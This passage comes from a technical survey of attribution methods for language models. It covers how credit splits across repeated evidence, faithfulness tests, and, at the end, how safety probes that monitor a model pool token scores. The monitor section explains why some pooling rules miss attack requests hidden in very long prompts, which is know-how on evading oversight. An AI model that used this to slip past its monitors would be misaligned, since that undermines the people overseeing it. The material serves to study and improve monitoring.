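Written reasoning is even more repetitive. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that at most 8.9% of reasoning steps were individually critical in any combination of model and benchmark. The other steps may still be necessary as a group. If a model wrote every step twice, no single step would be critical, but half of the text would still be necessary.

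Leave-one-out also misses an early step when later steps already contain its result, just as it misses a ticket price in the prompt once the model has written down the total. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (Wang, Liu and Ren, 2026) therefore uses integrated gradients and adds up the absolute scores within each segment of the reasoning, adjusted for length. In a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, 30% to 40% of the segments held 80% of the total score. But integrated gradients also keeps the words the model wrote fixed, so it doesn't fully solve the problem.

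### Backups inside the network

Redundancy can also arise between a network's components. Ablating an attention head changes the residual stream that every later component receives, and some of those components may then change their output in a way that restores the answer. This is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated, another compensated. This happened even though the models were trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious reason for backups to develop.

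*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for single heads. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of a token. If no other component reacted, ablating the head would change the logit by exactly the change in its direct effect. Anything else is self-repair:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

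If the direct effect falls by 2 but the logit falls by only 0.5, other components have made up the remaining 1.5. Many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B showed partial self-repair when tested on a million tokens of the model's training data.

Both sentences about the notice period are present in the original run, whereas a backup head may do almost nothing until the main head fails. Splitting the credit equally between the two heads would therefore misdescribe the original run. The score of 2 is correct for what the main head contributed, and 0.5 is correct for what happens without it. Anyone reporting an attribution needs to state which of the two it measures.

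### Random deletions with ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) turned random half-deletion into a practical method. It treats each sentence as a piece, deletes random halves of the context 32 or more times, and fits the linear model to the log-odds of the original response. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero. Because most responses depend on only a few sentences, this approach needs few deletions. The number grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences but only logarithmically with the length of the context. In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. ContextCite also ranked a planted malicious instruction first in more than 95% of tests. Single words were harder to score than sentences, perhaps because a response depends on many words at once and words interact more strongly.

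Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues expected the linear model to fail when many sentences contain the same information. Yuan, Yao and colleagues found a milder version of this failure when they ran ContextCite with 128 deletions on the text version of their documents. When a copy was present, the marked passage got about a third of its normal score, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. The copies together still got about as much as a single unrepeated passage. This is close to the idealised calculation, which gives each of two copies a half and each of three copies a quarter.

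Adding up the scores of known copies therefore works when there are two or three copies. With five, the idealised total is only 5/16 (31%), and LASSO may remove even that.

The usual check on ContextCite is to hold back a few of the random deletions and test whether the linear model predicts their effects. This can expose a poor fit when a fact has a few copies, but it can't reveal a fact with 20 copies, because the held-back contexts, like those used for fitting, will almost certainly contain at least one copy.

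### Scoring only unique information

In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied redundancy by adding duplicates, paraphrases and overlapping passages to GPT-2 prompts. They compared explanations only where the model's output stayed the same, so a change in output could not account for any change in the scores.

Their own score measures how much information a piece $C_i$ provides about the output $T$ once the rest of the context is known:

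$$\Delta_i = I(C_i;\, T \mid \text{all other pieces})$$

Dividing by the total turns these amounts into shares. The aim, a reasonable one, is to stop repetition from inflating a source's importance. If an attacker plants the same false claim in five retrieved documents, an explanation should not present them as five independent sources.

However, two identical pieces both score zero, as they do under leave-one-out. Sengupta and colleagues prove this from the fact that each piece is fully predictable from the other. The result conflicts with their illustration, in which two people give the same directions to a café and the first gets most of the credit. It also conflicts with their claim that adding redundant context leaves the original scores unchanged, because adding an exact copy of an informative sentence drops that sentence's score to zero.

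The experiments are small and don't show an advantage over leave-one-out. In a test on 30 examples with overlapping passages, the new score and leave-one-out had identical results on both measures, including standard deviations. In a separate test with duplicates, attention split credit among the copies least, scoring 0.29 on the paper's own measure compared with 0.50 for the new score. Sengupta and colleagues have shown why repetition should not multiply credit, but giving repeated evidence no credit is no better for someone who needs to know what the answer is based on.

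### Masking everything, then dividing the change

DeltaTrace, published in October 2026, starts with the joint effect. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, run the model once on the original prompt and once with all the chosen context tokens replaced by an end-of-sequence token. Both runs score the same stored response. With every copy masked at once, no other copy is left to hide the effect. The method then divides the change in the response's log-probability, $\Delta F$, among the masked tokens so that

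$$\sum_i A_i = \Delta F$$

where $A_i$ is the score of token $i$ and can be negative.

To divide the change, DeltaTrace works backwards through the network as a gradient calculation does, but with different slopes. Suppose a unit adds up its inputs and caps the result at 1. Two copies of a fact each send it a 1, so the sum is 2 and the output is 1. The slope at 2 is zero, so an ordinary gradient gives neither copy any credit. In the masked run, the sum and the output are both 0. DeltaTrace uses the slope of the straight line between the two runs, which is 1/2, so each copy gets a credit of 1/2.

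The method splits the joint effect of two multiplied quantities, such as attention weights and value vectors, equally between them. A token can therefore get credit for changing where a head attends. Tracing methods that freeze attention omit this effect.

Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with six other methods on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks, using Qwen3-8B. DeltaTrace scored best in a deletion test on ten of the tasks. FlashTrace, which traces evidence back through written reasoning step by step, scored best on the other three, all of which required the model to look up several keys at once. On the tasks that hide facts among distractors, DeltaTrace recovered 6 to 24 percentage points more of the hidden evidence than FlashTrace. DeltaTrace needs two forward passes and one backward pass, and its additional memory grows only linearly with the length of the text.

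None of these tasks tests how credit divides among copies of a fact, so the good results don't confirm the calculation above. The division also depends on the choice of replacement token, which affects $\Delta F$, and on the rule for joint effects, which determines how $\Delta F is shared. If the user leaves one copy unmasked, for example in the question, the old problem returns.

### Learning from leave-one-out scores and beating them

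Jevidence, published in November 2026, replaces deletion with a probe that reads attention weights. Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, built it for System One models, language models that choose from a fixed list of answers in a single forward pass without writing any text. They split documents into units such as sentences and table rows and computed leave-one-out scores for the units in 44,747 training questions. The probe learned to predict these scores from the attention that each unit receives:

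$$s_j = \sum_h \theta_h\, A_{T}(j,h) + \sum_h \theta'_h\, \bar{A}(j,h)$$

Here $A_T(j,h)$ is the attention from the last prompt token to unit $j$ in head $h$, and $\bar{A}(j,h)$ is the average attention from several positions just before that token. The weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the same for every question.

The test used 3,279 questions for which people had marked the supporting evidence. The table gives the percentage of questions on which a method's top-ranked unit was part of the marked evidence. Jeff-1.1-Large is a decision model based on Gemma-4-31B.

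| Method | Jeff-1.1-Large | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jevidence | 90.3 | 88.9 | 77.9 |
| ContextCite, 128 deletions | 86.4 | 79.2 | 81.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 78.4 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
| Kernel SHAP, 32 deletions | 62.6 | 54.4 | 54.0 |
| AT2 | 54.9 | 41.5 | 45.3 |

Jevidence added 2% to 7% to the time of the original forward pass. Leave-one-out took 33 to 36 times as long as Jevidence, and ContextCite took 68 to 88 times as long.

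It seems odd that a probe trained only on leave-one-out scores should beat them. Cheng and colleagues investigated this by sorting the questions into four categories according to what happened when they deleted marked units:

- **One unit matters:** deleting a single marked unit lowers the probability of the model's answer by at least 0.05.
- **Only the group matters:** no single deletion does this, but deleting all the marked units together does.
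- **Evidence elsewhere too:** deleting all the marked units has little effect, but they are enough to preserve the answer without the rest of the document, and deleting the whole document changes it.
- **Document not needed:** all remaining questions, mostly ones that the model can answer without the document.

Where one unit mattered, Jevidence led leave-one-out by only 1.2 points on Jeff-1.1-Large and 4.6 on Gemma-4-31B. In the other three categories, it led by 20 to 30 points on Jeff-1.1-Large and 34 to 42 on Gemma-4-31B. This is probably because the probe has only a few hundred weights, so it can't memorise which sentences scored zero and instead learns which heads attend to evidence in the questions where leave-one-out works. The same heads probably also attend to evidence that is repeated.

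However, only part of this lead reflects a better explanation of the model. Jevidence is designed to find the evidence that people marked, which may differ from what influenced the output. When the evidence matters only as a group, leave-one-out misses something the model used. But when the model doesn't need the document, a score near zero is correct, and a method that highlights the marked sentence misrepresents the decision. Cheng and colleagues also report that Jevidence often finds the evidence for the right answer when the model has chosen a wrong one. This helps someone check the decision but doesn't explain the mistake.

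Changing AT2 into Jevidence one step at a time raised the average over eight models from 46.8% to 85.4%. Using only the layers that can attend to the whole prompt brought it to 56.0%, and training on single-unit deletions instead of random ones brought it to 63.1%. The largest gain, to 83.5%, came from reading attention at the positions just before the last prompt token instead of at the last token. The remaining changes added 1.9 points.

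Those positions are largely formatting tokens. In the example prompt for Jeff-1.1-Large, the user's message ends with a closing bracket, followed by an end-of-turn marker, the header for the model's turn and an empty reasoning block. The window covers 3 to 15 positions, depending on the model. In Gemma-4-31B, a probe that read only the last position ranked a marked unit first on 48.9% of questions, compared with 90.6% for one that read only the positions before it. This pattern would make sense if the template tokens collect evidence from the document and the last token then reads from the template tokens. Attention weights alone can't establish that, and Cheng and colleagues did not patch the template tokens to test it.

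### What each remedy costs and where it fails

The simplest remedy is to delete larger units. If the two sentences about the notice period are in the same paragraph, deleting the paragraph removes both. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that measured redundancy in written reasoning fell from 0.51 to 0.33 when the units were paragraphs instead of sentences. But larger units don't help when one copy is in clause 4 and the other is 30 pages later, and they make the explanation less precise.

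Averaging token scores over a large unit can also hide evidence concentrated in a few tokens. If one token in a 100-token paragraph scores 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.01, while the sum and the highest score are both 1. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found this kind of dilution when tracing outputs to training documents, where the evidence was in a small part of each document.

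Group deletion works at any distance, but it requires knowing which units to delete together. A document with 36 units has 630 possible pairs and 7,140 possible triples, so testing them all is rarely practical. Yuan, Yao and colleagues had a vision-language model write down the fact in the marked passage, searched for similar passages, and asked the model whether each one stated the same fact. Covering the passages it accepted had 78% of the effect of covering all the annotated copies. Covering every passage that contained the same number or phrase worked at least as well, but it covered three times the area, and only 27% of the additional passages were real copies.

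Shapley values can be computed without a list of copies, but they take a lot of computation. Each random order of a 36-unit document takes about 36 runs of the model, so 100 orders take about 3,600 runs. If the document contained 20 copies of a fact, 100 orders would give each copy a score of 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.02. Kernel SHAP estimates the values from fewer runs by fitting a weighted linear model. With 32 deletions, it did worse than leave-one-out on all three models in the Jevidence table, probably because the estimates were too noisy.

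*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out. It estimates the effect of each individual deletion with a number of model evaluations that depends on the desired accuracy rather than the length of the prompt, assuming that the output changes smoothly as tokens fade out. For repeated evidence, the algorithm would still give the same zeros as leave-one-out.

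| Remedy | Model runs per explanation | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Larger units | One per unit | Misses copies in different units |
| Group deletion | One per group, plus the search for copies | Misses copies that the search doesn't find |
| ContextCite | 32 to 128 | Credit nearly vanishes with many copies |
| Shapley sampling | Often thousands | Noisy with few runs |
| DeltaTrace | Two forward, one backward | Shares depend on the replacement token and the splitting rule |
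| Jevidence | None beyond the original, after training | May highlight evidence that the model didn't use |

For a single important explanation, group deletion is usually the best place to start. An engineer can use Jevidence or a text search to find passages that may contain the same fact, delete them together, and compare the drop with their separate leave-one-out scores. With five candidate passages, this takes seven runs, including the original. If the model still gives the same answer after the joint deletion, either the search missed a copy or the model didn't need the passages. Deleting the whole document takes one more run and shows whether the model could have answered from memory.

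## Checking whether an explanation is faithful

If an attribution method gives clause 4 of a contract a score of 0.8 and clause 9 a score of 0.01, changing clause 4 should affect the model's answer far more than changing clause 9. Most faithfulness tests check predictions like this by altering the prompt and measuring the output. But removing commas, newlines or the BOS token can disrupt the model's output regardless of what evidence those tokens held, so a test can pass a bad explanation or fail a good one.

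### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes tokens from the highest score down, and an insertion test restores them in the same order to a prompt with everything removed. If $f_k$ is the output after $k$ of $K$ steps, the normalised curves are

$$r_k^{\text{del}} = \frac{f_k^{\text{del}} - f_K^{\text{del}}}{f_0^{\text{del}} - f_K^{\text{del}}}, \qquad r_k^{\text{ins}} = \frac{f_k^{\text{ins}} - f_0^{\text{ins}}}{f_K^{\text{ins}} - f_0^{\text{ins}}}$$

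The deletion curve runs from 1 to 0 and the insertion curve from 0 to 1. The usual summary is the area under each curve. A good ranking has a small deletion area, because the output falls early, and a large insertion area, because the output recovers early.

Normalising hides how much the output changed. Falls from 0.50 to 0.48 and from 0.99 to 0.01 both give a curve from 1 to 0, so a report should include the raw endpoints. When testing VTRACE, Yuan and colleagues also replace each point on the deletion curve with the lowest value so far, which can exaggerate accidental damage. Suppose deleting a newline disrupts the model's output and the next deletion partly restores it, so the curve runs 1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.5, 0. Its area is 0.48. Using the lowest value so far changes the curve to 1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0 and reduces the area to 0.28. Since a lower area is better, the same ranking gets a much better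 score.

Areas are also hard to compare across models. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) showed that the best and worst possible areas depend on the model, so a higher score on one model doesn't mean its explanations are more faithful.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are simpler, because they use one set of highlighted tokens $e$ instead of a whole ranking. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) gives the standard definitions, which come from DeYoung and colleagues. For one example with predicted label $\hat y$, they are:

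$$\text{comp} = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x \setminus e), \qquad \text{suff} = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid e)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the probability of the model's original prediction after deleting the highlighted tokens, and it should be high if the explanation is faithful. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those tokens, and it should be close to zero.

### Damage from the deletion itself

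Removing the BOS token raises the loss of Llama models, so a method that ranks this empty token first can get an early drop in its deletion curve without finding any relevant evidence. Deleting punctuation also lowered accuracy in tests by Razzhigaev and colleagues, probably in part because the text became harder to read.

The same damage can lower a method's score even when its attributions are correct. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports a common variant that also deletes tokens in reverse order, lowest scores first, and measures the area between the two curves. If a method correctly gives commas low scores, the reverse test deletes them first. The output may then fall early, as if the method had overlooked important evidence. Sufficiency has the same problem, because a few highlighted words without punctuation or a chat template hardly resemble a normal prompt.

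A control can separate the effect of losing evidence from the damage that deleting tokens does to the prompt. In a hypothetical example, a model gives its answer a probability of 0.90. Method A's ten highest-scoring tokens are six commas and newlines and four words, while Method B's are all words. Each method's control deletes ten random tokens of the same types from elsewhere in the prompt.

| Loss of probability | Method A | Method B |
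|---|---|---|
| Deleting the top ten tokens | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Deleting random tokens of the same types | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Method A has the higher raw score, but removing any six formatting tokens and four words would have produced 0.30 of it. Only the remaining 0.10 is evidence for Method A's ranking, half as much as for Method B. A control that ignored token types would not reveal this, because ten tokens drawn at random from ordinary text are mostly words.

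An engineer should draw many random sets of tokens, say 100, and count how many cause a drop of at least 0.40 when deleted. If 20 of them do, Method A's advantage could easily be luck. The random tokens should also come from positions similar to those of the tokens Method A picked, since deleting text near the question may have a larger effect than deleting text pages earlier.

A matched control can also subtract real evidence. If every comma in a film review carries some sentiment, deleting random commas removes some of that sentiment. The 0.10 therefore supports choosing these ten tokens over similar ones, but it doesn't measure everything they carry. Patching their states is a better test of how much they carry.

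BOS and chat-template markers usually have no match in the prompt, so they are best left in place for every method. For example, *TabSHAP* (2026) deletes only the data fields from prompts that contain tables, leaves the instructions and response template in place, and compares its ranking with a random order.

### Repeated evidence and flat curves

Redundancy distorts these scores even when deletion does no other damage. Suppose a prompt has ten sentences and the model answers correctly as long as at least one copy of a fact remains. A perfect ranking deletes the copies first, so the output falls after the first deletion if there is one copy, but only after the third if there are three. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for a perfect order and the average area for a random one.

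| Order | Deletion, one copy | Deletion, three copies | Insertion, one copy | Insertion, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

When three sentences carry the same evidence, a perfect explanation's deletion score is five times worse than it would be without the redundancy. A random order also scores well on insertion, because restoring any one of the three copies is enough. A full deletion curve still clearly separates the perfect order from a random one, provided the test includes a random control. But if the test stops after deleting two sentences, at least one copy remains, so neither order lowers the model's output and even a perfect explanation gets a comprehensiveness score of zero.

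*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) describes a test that removes the top-ranked tokens from the whole dataset, trains a new model on what remains, and compares the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random tokens. Retraining gets the model used to inputs with missing tokens. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) notes that retraining tests can't distinguish an unfaithful explanation from redundancy in the dataset. Ranking the tokens again after each round of removal can expose other tokens that carry the same information. But the result still describes the retrained models, not the one that produced the original answer.

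### What to put in place of a token

A test that removes part of a prompt without shortening it has to replace the removed text with something, and the choice of replacement can decide which method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a model that outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. Replacing inputs with zero favours methods such as integrated gradients, while adding random noise favours plain gradients. This is because zeroing an input removes its weight times its value, whereas the effect of noise depends only on the weight.

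In their experiments with image models, deletion rankings were unstable in the same way. Insertion rankings were more stable, but 80% of the insertion score came from heavily altered images unlike the training data, so a stable ranking can still be wrong. Altering text can cause a similar problem. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), for example, replaces deleted sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, which fills the prompt with formatting tokens that may have their own effects.

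Tests must also remove the same amount from each prompt for every method they compare. Some "soft" tests keep each word with a probability equal to its score. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that random scores kept an average of 80 words of a film review, while integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores also did better on the sufficiency measure (0.132 to 0.089, where higher is better). When they adjusted the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of words, most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. It is unclear whether the models needed that much context or the methods had ranked the top words badly.

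### Editing the prompt instead

A counterfactual test replaces the highlighted tokens with other words so that the prompt remains natural text. For the contract, an editor could change "30 days" to "60 days" and check whether the answer changes. If the summary also gives the notice period, the editor should change it there too. Otherwise the prompt contradicts itself, and the model may answer from the unedited copy.

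Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, automated this for text classification. They trained three language models as editors to fill in masked words so that a text fits a given label. For each text, they masked the 10% of tokens ranked highest by the attribution method and had the editor make the text fit the classifier's second choice of label. If the classification didn't change, they masked another 10%, up to half the text. They considered an attribution method better if it needed less masking to change the classification.

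The experiments used two kinds of Gemma-2B model, a version fine-tuned for each task and a general instruction-following version. An altered text counted as unnatural if a model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original texts. The table gives the percentage of altered film-review sentences that were unnatural by this measure, as ranges over three attribution methods.

| Replacement | Fine-tuned model | Instruction model |
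|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B editor | 0.7–1.3 | 1.4–1.7 |
| Pythia-2.8B editor | 0.4–0.9 | 1.3–2.6 |
| GPT-J editor | 0.7–2.0 | 6.4–10.9 |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3 | 19.9–81.4 |
| "Unknown" token | 0.6–1.8 | 97.3–99.8 |
| Mask token | 0.0–0.5 | 93.3–98.5 |
| Blocked attention | 0.0–0.1 | 62.6–80.9 |

Editing clearly keeps the text more natural for the instruction model. On that model, the three editors also ranked the attribution methods similarly, while the rankings from the other replacements differed. The low percentages for the fine-tuned model don't show that the text was natural, because fine-tuning can make a model worse at detecting odd text.

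The attribution methods did poorly. With the Pythia-1.4B editor and the fine-tuned model, changing the label required masking 33.5% of tokens in order of gradient length, compared with 44.6% in random order and 45.7% in order of integrated gradients. With the instruction model, the figures were 40.8% for the best method and 44.8% for random order. On news topics, no method consistently beat random selection. The 50% cap compresses these differences because a text whose label never changes is counted as 50%.

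A counterfactual test can also make a position look important because of the replacement token rather than the original one. In "This film is … good", replacing the ellipsis with "not" reverses the sentiment, even though the ellipsis contributed nothing to the original classification. A test of whether punctuation mattered should therefore replace it only with other punctuation.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* avoids a separate editor by averaging over the model's own alternatives. For a response $r$, the score of token $i$ is

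$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid x)}{\sum_v P(v \mid x_{-i})\, P(r \mid x_{i \to v})}$$

where $x_{i \to v}$ is the prompt with token $v$ in position $i$, and $P(v \mid x_{-i})$ is how likely the model considers $v$ there, given the words on both sides. The sum includes the original token. If the context makes a chat-template marker 99% certain, its score can't exceed $-\log 0.99$, or about 0.01, even if every alternative would ruin the response. This largely removes the damage from missing formatting tokens. But the method still changes one token at a time, so it misses repeated evidence just as leave-one-out does.

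### Planting evidence with a known location

If an engineer puts the evidence in the prompt, its location is known. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a sentence with an invented password in unrelated text and asked Llama-2-7B for the password. They measured the share of the total attribution score that fell on the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question. Even in short prompts, existing methods gave more than half of the score to the unrelated text, and beyond 2,000 tokens several did little better than giving every token an equal score. In one 1,000-token prompt, AT2 gave high scores to many punctuation marks and common words such as "the".

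However, a share of the total score is a harsh measure. If 50 relevant tokens score 20 each and 4,000 irrelevant ones score 1 each, the relevant tokens get only 20% of the total, even though they rank at the top. An engineer who needs only the best passages is better off checking where the planted sentence ranks. The test also covers only simple copying, so a method that passes may still fail to explain an answer that combines several facts.

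### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) proposed two conditions for a faithful attribution. The first, agreement, is that the scores predict the effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance. The second, validity, is that the model's training prepared it for those interventions.

A direct way to measure agreement is infidelity, which Sarpong and Commey trace to Yeh and colleagues. For random sets $S$ of deleted tokens, it is the average squared error of the predicted change:

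$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_S\Big[\Big(\sum_{i \in S} A_i - \big(f(x) - f(x_{-S})\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

How faithful an explanation appears depends heavily on which interventions are tested. Suppose either of two copies of a fact is enough for an answer, and both copies have leave-one-out scores of 0. These scores correctly predict that deleting either copy alone has no effect, but they miss the drop of 1 when both are deleted. If the test gives equal weight to deleting the first copy, the second, or both, the infidelity is 1/3. Scores of 1/2 each reduce it to 1/6, and the best possible scores, 1/3 each, reduce it to 1/9. No pair of scores can predict all three results by addition, so a claim of agreement means little without the list of interventions.

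Infidelity also favours methods fitted to the same kind of test. The explanation that minimises it is a least-squares fit to the measured effects, which is close to what ContextCite computes from random deletions. A fair comparison would include deletions that ContextCite wasn't fitted to, such as removing all known copies of a fact together.

Validity is harder to satisfy with an ordinary language model, because its training rarely if ever includes prompts with zeroed or masked tokens. Madsen and colleagues designed Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model, to meet this condition by masking random tokens during training at rates from 0% to 100%. A mask in place of a comma is therefore a normal input for the model. After training on about 1.35 trillion tokens, it came within roughly 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

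Steerling's token scores measure the effect of masking one token, so they are accurate for single masks by definition. When evidence is repeated, they can still be wrong about the effect of masking several tokens together. Even if the model is familiar with masked input, its output should change when masking a comma changes the meaning of a sentence.

### Attribution on real failures

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (April 2026), Tan, Zhang and colleagues tested whether attribution helps to explain mistakes on standard benchmarks. In each failed response, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have put the response back on course. They used AttnLRP, the relevance-propagation method described earlier, to explain the difference between the two tokens' logits. They excluded failures without a clear pair of tokens.

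| Benchmark | Task | Qwen3 models | Failures | Usable | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Agent tasks | 4B | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 0.6B | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 0.6B | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

About 196 of the 926 failures were usable, so the results cover only the minority of mistakes that one token could have corrected. A detailed analysis of 57 usable failures from IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus found that input attribution alone revealed a likely cause in 34 (60%) and none in the other 23 (40%). An attribution graph explained some of those 23, but a substantial fraction of the mathematics failures remained unexplained by either method. Input attribution was enough in most cases on IFEval, EvalPlus and GAIA2.

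One failure was visible from the input. The prompt forbade commas, but Qwen3-0.6B wrote one. The word "commas" in the instruction had little influence against the mistake, but a clear influence in the 4B model. Giving too little weight to relevant words was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. In another case, the model wrote "First" where it should have opened a pair of angle brackets. The input map showed evidence for both choices, but only the graph showed how support for "First" built up in layers 18 to 23 and outweighed the rest.

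These shares measure how often people found an explanation convincing, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The two annotators agreed on 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases before they discussed their definitions, and on 88% of a set of EvalPlus cases afterwards.

Tan and colleagues also ran a masking test on 60 failures. Masking an average of 1.7 of the tokens AttnLRP ranked highest made the model abandon its wrong token in every case. With gradient rankings, masking took an average of 3.7 tokens and worked in 96.7% of cases. This is some evidence that AttnLRP ranks tokens better than gradients do, but they report no matched random control, and they counted a case as fixed even if the model switched to a different wrong token.

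Tan and colleagues left BOS and other special tokens out when scaling the heatmaps because these tokens often received very high scores. This makes the words easier to compare, but it can hide the cause of a failure. In the graph for one mathematics problem, the wrong choice came mainly from BOS and the model's internal biases, with little influence from the reasoning in the text. A heatmap that omits such tokens should therefore include their share of the total score.

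### A checklist for a finished attribution

| Check | Failed result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a fact in a prompt of similar length | The fact ranks low | The method is unreliable for prompts like this one |
| Delete the top tokens and matched random tokens | The losses are similar | The ranking has no support, or copies of the evidence remain |
| Delete random formatting tokens | The output changes a lot | The deletion itself does damage, so use edits or patching |
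| Compare comprehensiveness with sufficiency | Deleting the highlighted tokens costs little, but they are enough alone | The evidence is repeated, or the model can answer without the prompt |
| Keep only the highlighted tokens | The answer fails, although deleting them also ruins it | The evidence needs other text, or the shortened prompt is too unnatural |
| Repeat the test with another replacement | The best method changes | The result depends on the test, so don't use it to choose a method |
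| Delete groups and compare the loss with the summed scores | The loss is larger than the sum | The scores miss repeated evidence |
| Delete groups and compare the loss with the summed scores | The loss is smaller than the sum | The scores count shared or interdependent evidence more than once |
| Edit the highlighted fact everywhere it appears | The answer stays the same | The model ignored the fact, or relied on memory or a copy that the edit missed |
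| Patch a high-scoring formatting token from a prompt with different evidence | The output stays the same | The token is probably a sink or a constant bias, or another token carries the same evidence |

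## Choosing which tokens a monitor should read

A monitor checks a language model during use and raises an alarm when it detects something its operators want to catch, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or a false citation. It can read the text, the attention weights or the internal states. Monitors that read internal states usually use a probe, which adds very little computation because the model has already produced the states.

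The operator of a monitor has to choose which token positions its probe reads. Suppose a user describes chest pain over several sentences and asks whether it can wait until Monday. A monitor for high-stakes conversations should flag this, although no single word is alarming. If the model collects the evidence at the end-of-turn token, as Pythia-2.8b collected sentiment at commas, a probe trained only on word tokens may miss it. A probe that reads the end-of-turn token may catch it, but that token appears in every conversation, so it doesn't show which sentences were responsible. To find them, the operator has to trace the evidence back to earlier tokens or delete sentences and see how the probe's score changes.

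Leaving out all template tokens can therefore be a mistake, though there is a good reason to leave out some. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, removed them when training a high-stakes probe on Llama-3.1-8B. Template tokens made up 53% of a training example, had the same text in every example and diluted the average score. Shorter messages are diluted more. If 30 template tokens score zero, including them reduces the average for a 20-token message to 40% of its original value, and the average for a 300-token message only to 91%.

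But tokens with the same text can have different states, and only the markers after the user's message can contain information about it. Dropping only the markers before the message would remove most of the dilution and keep any summary at the end of the turn.

### Four ways to combine token scores

A probe gives each token $t$ a score $s_t$, usually a weighted sum of the numbers in its state $x_t$. Pooling turns the scores of all $T$ tokens into one number, which the monitor compares with a threshold. The four common rules are

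$$\text{last} = s_T, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} s_t, \qquad \text{maximum} = \max_t s_t, \qquad \text{attention} = \sum_t \frac{e^{q\cdot x_t}}{\sum_u e^{q\cdot x_u}}\, s_t$$

where $q$ is a query vector that the probe learns in training. Last-token pooling makes sense because only the last position can draw on the whole text, but it relies on the model having moved the relevant evidence there.

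Suppose one token out of 500 scores 5 and the rest score 0. The maximum is 5, but the mean is only 0.01. If ordinary token scores have a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 500 independent scores has a standard deviation of about 0.045, so a rise of 0.01 is too small to distinguish from noise. The mean works better when the evidence is spread out. If all 500 tokens score 0.2 higher than usual, the mean rises by more than four times its standard deviation. The maximum also rises by 0.2, but that is less than its normal variation between prompts.

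The maximum causes false alarms in long prompts. If a harmless token crosses the threshold with probability 0.0001, the chance of at least one false alarm over 10,000 independent tokens is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

To reduce the false-alarm rate to 1%, the operator would need a threshold that only one harmless token in a million crosses. Neighbouring tokens often get similar scores, so a real monitor's rate would probably be below 63%, but it would still rise with the length of the text.

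Attention pooling can give a single decisive token most of the weight in a short prompt but almost none in a long one. If the attention score $q \cdot x_t$ is 8 for the decisive token and 0 for all others, the decisive token gets 86% of the weight among 500 tokens but only 0.3% among a million.

### Very long prompts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested this at Google DeepMind with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and chose each threshold on other short prompts. They tested the probes on prompts padded with code. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives percentage error rates on these long prompts.

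| Pooling rule | Attack requests missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 87.88 | 0.0 |
| Maximum, summed over 20 heads | 0.0 | 82.14 |
| Maximum of a moving average | 1.73 | 13.55 |
| Maximum over attention-weighted windows | 3.03 | 1.23 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34 | 1.17 |

The mean and the maximum failed as expected from the arithmetic. The thresholds also contributed to the failures, because a threshold that suits the maximum over a short prompt is too low for a prompt with hundreds of times as many tokens.

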